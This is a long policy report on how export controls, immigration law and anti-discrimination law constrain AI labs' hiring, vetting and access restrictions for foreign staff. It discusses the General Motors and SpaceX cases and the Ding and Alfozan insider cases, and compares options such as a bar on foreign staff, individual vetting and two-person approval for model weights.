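The main immigration provision is section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code, which dates from 1986. Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* traces it to concern for both American workers and immigrants with permission to work. The section bars employers from discriminating in hiring, recruitment or firing because of national origin or, for a "protected individual", citizenship status, according to the text in GovInfo's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*.

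Protected individuals are largely the same people whom the EAR exclude from the term "foreign person". However, section 1324b stops protecting green-card holders who don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, while export law still treats them like citizens.

| Person | License needed to see controlled technology in the US? | Protected from citizenship discrimination in hiring under section 1324b? |
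|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in China | No | Yes |
| Indian citizen with a new green card | No | Yes |
| Indian citizen with a green card who let the six months pass | No | No |
| Iranian citizen with asylum | No | Yes |
| Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa | Sometimes | No |

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also protects all five. It forbids employers with 15 or more employees to discriminate by national origin, meaning where a person or their ancestors came from, and it covers pay and assignments as well as hiring and firing. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that Title VII doesn't forbid citizenship requirements as such, but an employer can't use one as a cover for excluding people of a particular origin.

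The H-1B employee may have another claim under section 1981 of title 42, an older civil rights law. Some federal courts let noncitizens use it to sue private employers for citizenship discrimination.

### Why export rules don't justify hiring only citizens

Section 1324b allows citizenship discrimination that is needed to comply with a law, regulation or executive order, or that a government contract requires. This exception seldom helps employers with export controls.

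The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), a fact sheet for employers, notes that the EAR and the ITAR restrict the release of information but contain no hiring requirements. A lab needs no license to share controlled technology with a refugee in its San Francisco office, so export law never requires it to turn her away. Export law may require the lab to withhold a document from a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa, but she isn't a protected individual, so the lab doesn't need the exception in her case.

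If a government contract for classified work requires US citizens, a lab can limit only the jobs under that contract to citizens. It can't use the contract to exclude green-card holders from, for example, the team that maintains its public chatbot.

A lab that wanted to avoid deemed exports might hire only people who are not foreign persons, a group that includes refugees and green-card holders, and refuse to sponsor visas. This policy is much easier to defend under section 1324b than a citizens-only rule, because that section does not protect most of the people the policy excludes. But the Justice Department advises employers not to limit hiring by immigration status unless a law, contract or order requires it, and the policy could still lead to claims under Title VII or section 1981.

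A lab also has to distinguish citizenship from national origin. If a technology needs a license for China but not for Canada, the lab can treat a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa differently from a Canadian on a TN visa, but it can't treat a US citizen differently for having been born in Shanghai.

Title VII has its own exception for jobs subject to a national security requirement under a statute or executive order. A lab might be able to rely on it where export law requires a license, but not for vetting the lab does voluntarily. If the lab asks about foreign contacts before letting people handle model weights, it should ask everyone in that role, including people born in the United States.

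### General Motors

Elkins (2023), in *U.S. and General Motors reach settlement in discrimination case*, reports that until at least September 2021, General Motors' export compliance checks required green-card holders to produce an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. The company didn't need this document, and in April 2023 it agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties.

The new hire's green card already showed that they weren't a foreign person, so their passport was irrelevant to the export question. But demanding a passport could delay or exclude someone whose passport had expired.

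General Motors had also combined its export checks with its checks of workers' permission to work, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Settles Immigration-Based Discrimination Claims for $365,000* (2023). JURIST's *DOJ reaches $365,000 settlement with General Motors in discrimination dispute* (2023) reports that the Justice Department found "reasonable cause to believe" the company had engaged in unfair documentary practices. No court ruled on that finding. The settlement required the company to stop demanding foreign passports, revise its practices and train its staff, according to National Law Review.

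A lab could easily repeat this mistake with an onboarding form that tells every new hire to upload a passport "for work authorization and export compliance".

### SpaceX

In August 2023 the Justice Department made a broader accusation against the rocket company SpaceX. It alleged that from at least September 2018 to May 2022, SpaceX discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and refused to hire or consider them. SpaceX had claimed in job postings and public statements that under export law it could hire only U.S. citizens and green-card holders. The Department noted that the company recruited cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers.

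SpaceX denied wrongdoing. FOX 4's *Dept. of Justice wants to drop lawsuit against Elon Musk's SpaceX* quotes the company's argument that export laws put "strict limitations on who it can employ", and a post by Elon Musk claiming that the ITAR barred it from hiring people without permanent residency. The Justice Department had the better legal argument, because refugees and people with asylum aren't foreign persons, and some jobs, such as dishwashing, may involve no access to technical data.

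No judge decided that question. The Department had brought the case before an administrative law judge, a hearing officer inside the Department. SpaceX sued in federal court in Texas, arguing that this system was unconstitutional. In November 2023 the court found that argument likely to succeed and issued an injunction that stopped the Department's case, as Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025) reports.

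The government dropped the complaint on February 21, 2025, a month after the change of administration. The Justice Department's *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025) shows that the dismissal was "with prejudice", so the government can't bring the same claims again. SpaceX had not yet filed an answer. Other employers can't treat the dismissal as approval of SpaceX's hiring rule, though they could raise the same constitutional argument.

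### What the Justice Department enforces now

Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under U.S. Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (July 2024) reported that the government was still investigating companies that discriminated because they had misread export law. Since 2025, under its relaunched Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative, the Justice Department has instead publicized cases against employers that prefer visa holders to US workers.

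In the first settlement after the relaunch, the California technology recruiter Epik Solutions agreed to pay $71,916 for preferring H-1B holders, according to the Justice Department. Compunnel agreed to pay $255,420 in the ninth settlement, in a case about discouraging US workers from applying. Announcing another settlement, then Attorney General Pamela Bondi said that American workers seeking jobs in their own country "deserve priority".

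Large technology companies have paid far more in earlier cases. Facebook settled for $14 million over its visa and green-card practices, and the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Oversees a Record $18.25 Million Back-Pay Distribution* describes payments to US workers under a 2023 settlement with Apple. Under this initiative, the Justice Department (2026) also announced a settlement with OpenAI, a frontier lab, over discrimination against US workers.

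A lab therefore risks discriminating against green-card holders and refugees if it reserves a job for citizens, and against US workers if it writes a job advertisement around a foreign evaluator for whom it already holds an export license. The current Department seems more likely to pursue the second kind of case. But the statute hasn't changed, and a rejected refugee can file a charge and bring her own complaint if the Department doesn't act.

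### Hiring an evaluator, step by step

A lab hiring a chemist to test its internal models can say in the job advertisement that the work involves export-controlled information and that the lab may need government authorization for some hires. The lab shouldn't ask for US citizens only.

At the interview, the lab can ask every candidate whether they have permission to work in the United States and whether they will need a visa sponsor. It has no good reason to ask where they were born or which passport they hold.

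The export question can usually wait until after the offer. The fact sheet doesn't prohibit raising it earlier, and a lab might want to know sooner if the test starts in six weeks and a license takes two months. In that case, it can ask every candidate for the role a single yes-or-no question about whether they are a US citizen or national, a permanent resident, a refugee or a person with asylum. The compliance team should keep the answers from the interviewers. If an interviewer knows that the strongest candidate is a refugee and rejects her, the lab's decision will be much harder to defend.

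After the offer, the lab can ask for documents to confirm her status. If she has a green card, the export check ends there. If she is a foreign person, the lab needs to know her citizenships and permanent residencies, including past citizenships if the work might involve ITAR data. The Justice Department recommends telling workers that the employer is asking to find out whether it needs export authorization.

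The fact sheet also recommends making these checks only for workers whose positions require working with export-controlled items. The chemist's position clearly does, but a programmer who uses a filtered internal assistant and will probably never receive a controlled answer is a harder case. Just Security's proposal to check the immigration status of most employees goes further than the fact sheet's advice. Pillsbury, a law firm, warned in 2023 that the government's expectations could make export compliance harder.

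The advice is a best practice, not a prohibition, so a lab could probably justify a short status check for everyone with access to an internal model. It should record its reasons, ask everyone the same question, and collect further details only where a license might be necessary. Its case for asking would be weaker if it couldn't explain how the model might release controlled technology to a programmer.

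The lab must separately complete Form I-9, which every US employer uses to confirm that a new hire is allowed to work. The worker chooses which documents to show from an official list. She might present a driver's license and a Social Security card, which don't show whether she is a citizen. The lab can't reject them and ask for her green card in order to also settle the export question.

To keep the two checks apart, the lab can send separate requests, explain the purpose of each, and store the documents in separate files. The fact sheet also warns against writing export notes on the I-9. A worker may choose to show the same green card for both checks, as long as the lab hasn't told her to.

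If BIS refuses a license for the chemist, the lab can't let her do the controlled work. Withdrawing the offer is easiest to defend if that work is most of the job. If it is only one test a year, the lab should consider giving that test to someone else.

### Reassigning someone or cutting off a tool

Section 1324b matters less after someone has started work, because its general rule covers hiring, recruitment and firing but not day-to-day assignments. Title VII does cover assignments. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee challenging a transfer under Title VII has to show some harm to the terms of her job, but the harm needn't be significant. Moving an evaluator to less interesting work might be enough.

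The lab's reason for restricting an employee's work therefore matters. Suppose a planned test will probably produce technology that needs a license for China, and one evaluator is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa. The lab can take her off that test while it applies for a license, because the EAR prohibit releasing the technology to her without one. It should keep her pay unchanged, give her comparable work, and put her back on the test if BIS approves.

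The lab would have much less justification for ending her access to every internal model, including the one she uses to write code. It would have no justification for ending the access of a colleague who was born in Beijing and is now a US citizen.

A government order can give a lab a legal reason to withhold a model from staff who are foreign persons. Anthropic had such a reason for the two models covered by the June 2026 directive, but only while the directive lasted. Firing an engineer over the restriction would have been hard to justify, because it ended after 18 days and she could have worked on an older model until then.

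Visa rules also limit the lab's choices. An employer normally has to keep paying an H-1B worker her required wage even when it has no work for her, so the lab usually can't put her on unpaid leave while it waits for an export license. If the lab gives her new duties that differ substantially from those in her visa petition, it may have to file an amended petition.

### California's background check law

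Vetting staff for foreign influence also raises privacy questions. Many frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers reports that an outside firm prepares on someone's character, reputation or way of life. Just Security explains that an employer using such a report must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written authorization, and let them request a copy.

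Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

He has a point about some reports. Suppose a confidential source tells an investigator that a candidate's former supervisor works for a foreign intelligence service. If the candidate gets a copy of the report, she may be able to work out who the source was, and if she is a spy, she would also learn what the lab knows.

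But the act restricts labs less than the testimony implies. Its disclosure and copy requirements don't apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing. They also matter less if the lab's own staff interview the candidate and call her references, though California has separate rules for public records that an employer collects itself. The act mainly hinders routine checks by outside firms on people who aren't suspected of wrongdoing. Just Security gives no example of a lab that abandoned a check because of the act.

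Just Security proposes that Congress override the act and similar state laws for a defined set of sensitive AI roles. The override would remove the procedural requirements that hinder vetting and keep the other protections. This is narrower than exempting AI labs from background check law, but there are good objections to it.

The right to a copy of an investigator's report helps candidates correct mistakes. An investigator could confuse a candidate with someone who has the same name, or describe an ordinary academic conference in Shanghai as a meeting with officials. If the lab rejects her without showing her the report, she may never find out why. Congress could reduce this problem by having an independent reviewer check the report and give her a summary that protects the sources.

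Overriding state law might also achieve less than its supporters expect. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act has its own notice and consent rules, and generally requires an employer to give a candidate a copy of a background report before rejecting her because of it. The act's national security exception applies to federal agencies, not private companies. So even if Congress overrode California's law, a lab that withheld a report from a candidate could still violate the federal act.

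The number of people who would lose these rights under the exemption would depend on how Congress defined a sensitive role. It could be thousands if the definition covered everyone who uses an unreleased model, but it might be small if the definition covered only those who can copy weights or disable safeguards.

### The export certification on form I-129

A lab that sponsors a foreign employee has to address deemed exports before she arrives. Form I-129, which employers use to petition for several kinds of temporary worker, includes an export certification for H-1B, L-1 and O-1A workers, among others. According to Upadhyay, the employer can certify either that it needs no license to release controlled technology to the worker, or that it needs one and will get it before giving her access.

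Under the second option, the chemist can still join the lab, attend training and work on uncontrolled projects while BIS considers the application.

The certification covers the technology that the employer will release to the worker, so the lab has to predict what she will see. For a job involving internal models, it should find out:

- which models she will use, and with which safeguards
- whether she will test them on subjects that the control lists cover
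- whether she will read training code, technical documents or other people's transcripts
- which country or countries a release to her would count as an export to.

The first option probably fits a programmer from India who will use a filtered assistant and read uncontrolled code. The lab can't promise that the model will never give her a controlled answer, since even public models have produced what is probably technical data. But the form covers what the lab will release, which most naturally means the access it plans or expects to give her, not every answer a model could write. For an evaluator who will try to get production methods out of a model, the lab should choose the second option if any of those methods would need a license for the evaluator's country.

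The prediction may go out of date quickly, because an H-1B petition can last three years and a lab may replace its internal models several times in that period. The lab should record the facts behind its answer and review them when the employee changes teams or gets access to a model version with weaker safeguards.

Upadhyay warns employers against treating the certification as a routine checkbox, because it is a documented statement to the US government. If an immigration lawyer chose the first option without asking what the employee would do, and investigators later found controlled transcripts in the employee's account, the form would count against the employer. An honest mistake about a model's future answers is much less serious than ignoring a testing plan already on file when certifying.

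### Immigration limits on hiring

Export rules affect only the people a lab can hire. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent* that Anthropic, in its S-1, calls talent "one of our most important advantages". The company also warns investors that immigration policy changes restricting the flow of professional and technical workers "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees".

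This warning concerns general policy, which would affect every lab. A separate warning covers visa actions aimed at Anthropic's own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes that this second warning doesn't name an administration or describe any actual visa case.

There is already some evidence of the general risk. In September 2025 the administration introduced a $100,000 fee for certain H-1B petitions, and it has since extended the fee to September 21, 2027, according to Hindustan Times. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck the fee down in June 2026, although another judge had earlier upheld it. The government has appealed, and as of late October, court orders still prevented it from collecting the fee.

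The administration has separately proposed a fee of $103,265, which would be added to the first if both survive. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Meta, has asked the government to withdraw the proposal. Anthropic could afford such fees more easily than a small safety organization that wants to hire one foreign evaluator.

*Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) describes another proposal, which would end the 60-day grace period that lets foreign workers stay in the country after losing a job. If it were adopted, an evaluator dismissed because her lab couldn't get an export license would lose the time she now has to find another employer.

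## Would restricting foreign staff make AI labs more secure?

Barring foreign staff would reduce unlicensed releases, because an employee who can't open an internal model receives nothing from it. Licenses and access limits can achieve much the same with fewer drawbacks. The main argument for going further is that keeping foreign staff away from the most advanced models would make those models harder for other governments to steal.

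### How many people would a bar affect?

Company-level figures on foreign staff are not public. Just Security cites three figures about AI researchers in general, but none of them measures how many are foreign persons in the legal sense.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that as of July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That group includes people who are not foreign persons, such as someone born in Toronto who became a US citizen as a child, or an American from Ohio with a doctorate from Oxford.

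The other two figures come from the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38 percent of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had undergraduate degrees from China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. These figures measure where researchers earned their undergraduate degrees, not their citizenship or where they work now. They would include a Chinese-educated researcher who has become a US citizen but leave out a Chinese citizen who took her first degree in California.

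MacroPolo also found that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. The figure presumably covers some group of leading researchers, since it can hardly include everyone who has studied AI in China. The word "institutions" suggests that it counts universities as well as companies. The figure is good evidence that the United States attracts Chinese-trained researchers, but it doesn't show how many of them have green cards.

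These differences matter because people use such figures to predict a ban's effects. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, and concludes that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most of the labs' own engineers. That conclusion doesn't follow, even if the 70 percent is right. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff and 700 were born abroad. If 300 of the 700 have become citizens and 200 have green cards, a bar on foreign persons would affect the remaining 200, or a fifth of the technical staff.

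That would still be a serious loss, and the people affected might be hard to replace. The Institute for Progress's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), which argues for easier immigration, reports that most PhD-level AI talent in the United States is foreign-born. Researchers who recently finished a doctorate are probably more likely than their senior colleagues to be on temporary visas.

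### The case for a bar

A foreign government that obtained a leading model's weights could use them at once, and the lab could never get them back. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* warns that the most advanced American models are vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which could rapidly adapt stolen weights for its own use. The national security publication War on the Rocks (2025) compares labs working toward advanced AI to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs, and argues that rival intelligence services already target the AI labs.

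If one theft could do that much harm, it might be reasonable to exclude many innocent people to stop one thief. A foreign government also has more ways to pressure its own citizens than to pressure Americans. It can threaten their parents, refuse to renew their passports or take their property. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, so a Chinese employee who doesn't want to spy may have to choose between her country's law and her employer.

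Vetting can miss this kind of pressure because the pressure may start after the lab has checked her. A bar doesn't depend on anyone judging her character correctly.

An insider can also do harm without stealing a model. Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI, and has raised concerns about foreign nationals at AI companies. She told Fox News Digital, in remarks carried by Mint, that a spy could find out what a company is working on and who its partners are. This supports restricting more than model access, since people learn such things in meetings and over lunch.

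Two recent cases involving engineers from abroad, one at Google and one at OpenAI, give supporters of restrictions only weak evidence for barring foreign persons.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that train its AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom networking component.

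Around June 2022 Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he told Google about neither. Prosecutors said that while he was in China, an intern scanned his badge to make it look as though he was in the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he stole the secrets "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China". But in August the trial judge overturned the espionage convictions. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported that there was not enough evidence that Ding knew or intended that his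 conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. In October, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was appealing and that the State Department had sanctioned his business network.

Ding became a lawful permanent resident in 2021, before the first upload, so by then Google needed no license to show him controlled technology in California. The jury convicted him of espionage and theft, not export violations.

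A bar on foreign staff doing sensitive work might still have made a difference earlier, because Ding was a foreign person for about his first two years at Google, unless he had some other protected status. Google might not have hired him in 2019 if it couldn't have given him sensitive work. But if it had hired him for other work and lifted the restriction when he got his green card, he would have had months of full access before he started copying files.

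### The OpenAI engineer

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) states that meetings in the room frequently involved highly confidential research and strategy, and that he had no authority to attend them.

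The allegation against Alfozan has not been proven. He has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, which is using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that the trial is expected in January.

Prosecutors have described several links between the accused OpenAI employee and Saudi Arabia. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that, according to the government, a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit him for an AI project there. The Saudi consulate also offered to pay his bond. These contacts could fit espionage, but also an engineer looking for his next job and a government helping a citizen in trouble abroad.

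Alfozan's defense wrote in November that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. The judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond.

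Metz and Mekelburg report that Alfozan has had a green card since 2020 and, according to his lawyers, was close to becoming a US citizen. The deemed export rule therefore did not cover him while he worked at OpenAI. He also wouldn't have counted as foreign-trained under MacroPolo's measure, because his first degree is from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The FBI arrested a Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging a company conference room. If he did plant the recorder, a ban on using internal models would not have stopped him. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The room had no security camera when the recorder was planted.

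Prosecutors allege that former OpenAI engineer Alfozan asked an internal tool about meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi state AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays a Fortune report. If so, the tool let him look for information about government relations that he may not have needed for his job. Limiting what every employee can search with internal tools would address that directly.

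### What the two cases can and can't show

Neither man was a foreign person under the export rules during the conduct prosecutors describe, so a bar based on that definition would not have covered either of them. An executive order reserving certain jobs for citizens would also exclude green-card holders, and section 1324b would let labs follow it. But that order would have stopped excluding Alfozan once he became a citizen. To be sure of excluding people like him, the government would have to restrict Americans by birthplace, which would raise far more serious legal and moral problems.

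Two cases are also weak evidence of how common insider spying is. Spies who succeed may never appear in court records, so the real number could be much higher. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* mentions a former AI researcher who suggested that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic, but he offered no evidence, so his claim shouldn't count for much yet.

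Citizens steal secrets too. The US government gives security clearances almost exclusively to citizens, after investigations far more thorough than a private company can manage, yet some of them have become spies. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent born in Chicago, sold secrets to Moscow over two decades. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to sell restricted information about submarine reactors to another country. Both volunteered, without any foreign government threatening their families. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, guidance from an industry body founded by the leading labs, recommends programs to detect insider threats among company personnel generally.

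Excluding foreign persons would still reduce security risk if they are more likely than other employees to come under pressure from a foreign government. The size of the reduction depends on how much more likely they are and on the lab's other protections.

Suppose 20 employees can copy a model's weights. Six are foreign persons, who each pose a risk of 3 units, and the other 14 each pose a risk of 1. The lab can replace the six with people who pose a risk of 1. It can also require two people to approve every operation on the weights, which in this example stops 80% of attempts.

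risk now = (6 × 3) + (14 × 1) = 32

with a bar = 20 × 1 = 20

with two-person approval = 32 × 20% = 6.4

with both = 20 × 20% = 4

The bar on foreign staff alone cuts the risk by 38%, and two-person approval alone cuts it by 80%. The bar removes 12 units of risk when it is the only protection, but only 2.4 when the lab already has two-person approval.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If each foreign person had a risk of 10 units, the bar alone would cut the total from 74 to 20 (73%). If foreign persons were no riskier than anyone else, the bar would not reduce the total at all. There is no public estimate of how much riskier foreign persons are, if at all, at AI labs, and much of the disagreement about a bar comes from different guesses about this. Two-person approval helps whichever guess is right, because it also protects against dishonest Americans.

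### What exclusion would cost

The most direct drawback of barring foreign employees is losing the work they would otherwise do. Some of this is security work, including the weapons-related tests for which Bloomfield and colleagues want European and Canadian experts. A lab that excluded these experts might protect its model from theft slightly better but know less about how the model could help a terrorist.

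Barred researchers might also take their skills elsewhere. Just Security calls China the principal alternative destination and notes that Beijing recruits researchers, including some with no previous ties to China, through programs such as Qiming. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, calls nationality-based exclusion "strategic self-harm" that would push talent abroad and speed up China's efforts to build its own capacity.

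Simon wants education and fundamental research to be open by default, with "targeted safeguards" in clearly defined sensitive areas. An unreleased model with strong hacking abilities could well fall into one of those areas. His argument is therefore stronger against a ban on hiring Chinese graduates than against a rule that keeps a few dozen people away from model weights.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that a scientist whom the government denies a research grant on security grounds still has her idea, and now has a reason to seek money elsewhere, possibly from a hostile government. A lab employee who lost her access would likewise keep what she had learned, and might feel less loyal to the lab. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law would discourage her from using that knowledge, but they are hard to enforce in China.

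None of these works measures how many researchers would leave, or where they would go. A Canadian who lost access in San Francisco would probably be more likely to join a lab in Toronto or London than one in Beijing. The June 2026 order doesn't help answer the question, because it ended after 18 days, before most people could have found another job.

Other countries did react to the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese lab Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day and promoted its borderless access, while a Japanese lab advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Z.ai can't have built a model overnight, so the order influenced at most the timing and marketing of the release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, warns that the order would encourage Europe and the United Kingdom to develop their own models. It mentions a plan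 by BAE Systems and other companies for a "fully sovereign" British model.

These reactions were mainly to customers abroad losing a service. A ban that applied only to employees of US labs would not affect those customers, so allied governments would have less reason to object. They might still object to a rule that treated a British researcher in San Francisco as a security risk while the US asked Britain to share intelligence about AI.

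### Four options compared

Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials considered a bar on foreign staff but left it out of the June executive order because of industry opposition. Such a bar would be quick to apply and would prevent most deemed export violations. It would not cover permanent residents or citizens, and it would harm labs more than the other options would, through lost staff and slower testing.

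Just Security proposes individual vetting instead, with stricter checks for people whose access could do more harm. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) includes personnel security as one of five parts of a national program to protect AI systems, along with hardware, software, facilities and support across all of them. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) similarly argues that the federal government must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

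Vetting could have caught Ding only if Google had repeated it after he joined in 2019, because he became involved with outside companies three years later. A later check might have turned up his undisclosed business in China.

Alfozan's case shows the opposite problem. According to his lawyers, he traveled between the United States and Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years, and a review of foreign contacts would have flagged that. The review would also flag many innocent people who visit their families, and it would miss an employee with no foreign ties who decides to sell secrets for money.

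The published control that Mayer Brown suggests would use ECCN 0Y521, a holding category. BIS used it in 2020 for software that analyzes geospatial imagery, and required a license for every country except Canada. An AI version could set a threshold, such as a score on a test of hacking ability.

The effect on staff would depend on whether BIS listed the weights as technology, under 0E521, or as software, under 0D521. If they were listed as software, a lab could argue that they are object code and therefore outside the deemed export rule. Neither listing would clearly cover someone who only types prompts. A threshold could also become outdated within months, and labs might design models to score just below it.

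The fourth option is guidance on model outputs, which Khawam and Schnabel have urged the agencies to address. BIS and DDTC could explain when a new combination of public facts counts as controlled, and which precautions would count in a lab's favor after an accidental release. Just Security also recommends that they publish a framework for vetting foreign persons with sensitive access. Guidance would require little beyond officials' time, but an overly broad version could lead nervous labs to exclude more people than they do now. Because guidance mainly helps honest employees follow the law, it would do almost nothing about dishonest ones.

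| Option | Who has proposed it | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on foreign staff | Administration officials, reportedly | Most deemed exports, and spies who are foreign persons | Permanent residents and citizens, including Ding from 2021 and Alfozan | Lost researchers and weaker testing |
| Individual vetting | Just Security | Undisclosed foreign employers and risky contacts, whatever the person's status | People with clean records, and changes since the last check | Intrusive checks and false alarms |
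| Published control with thresholds | Mayer Brown | Unlicensed transfers of the most capable models | Controlled answers from weaker models, and theft by people who need no license | Licensing delays and frequent updates |
| Guidance on outputs | Khawam and Schnabel | Accidental releases of controlled information | Deliberate theft | Officials' time, and a risk of overcaution |

A lab or a government could combine guidance, vetting and a published control. Guidance deals with accidental releases, while vetting deals with deliberate theft and works best alongside limits on what any one person can copy. A published control would mainly replace surprise letters like the one Anthropic received in June.

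The hardest choice is whether to add a citizens-only rule for the few jobs that involve copying weights or disabling safeguards. This would affect far fewer people than a general bar on foreign staff, and the government already has similar rules for classified work. The rule might be justified if intelligence agencies have evidence that foreign services are recruiting or threatening these staff. Without such evidence, vetting everyone in those jobs and requiring two people to approve each operation would probably achieve most of the benefit, and the lab could keep a Canadian security engineer who may be its best person for protecting the weights.
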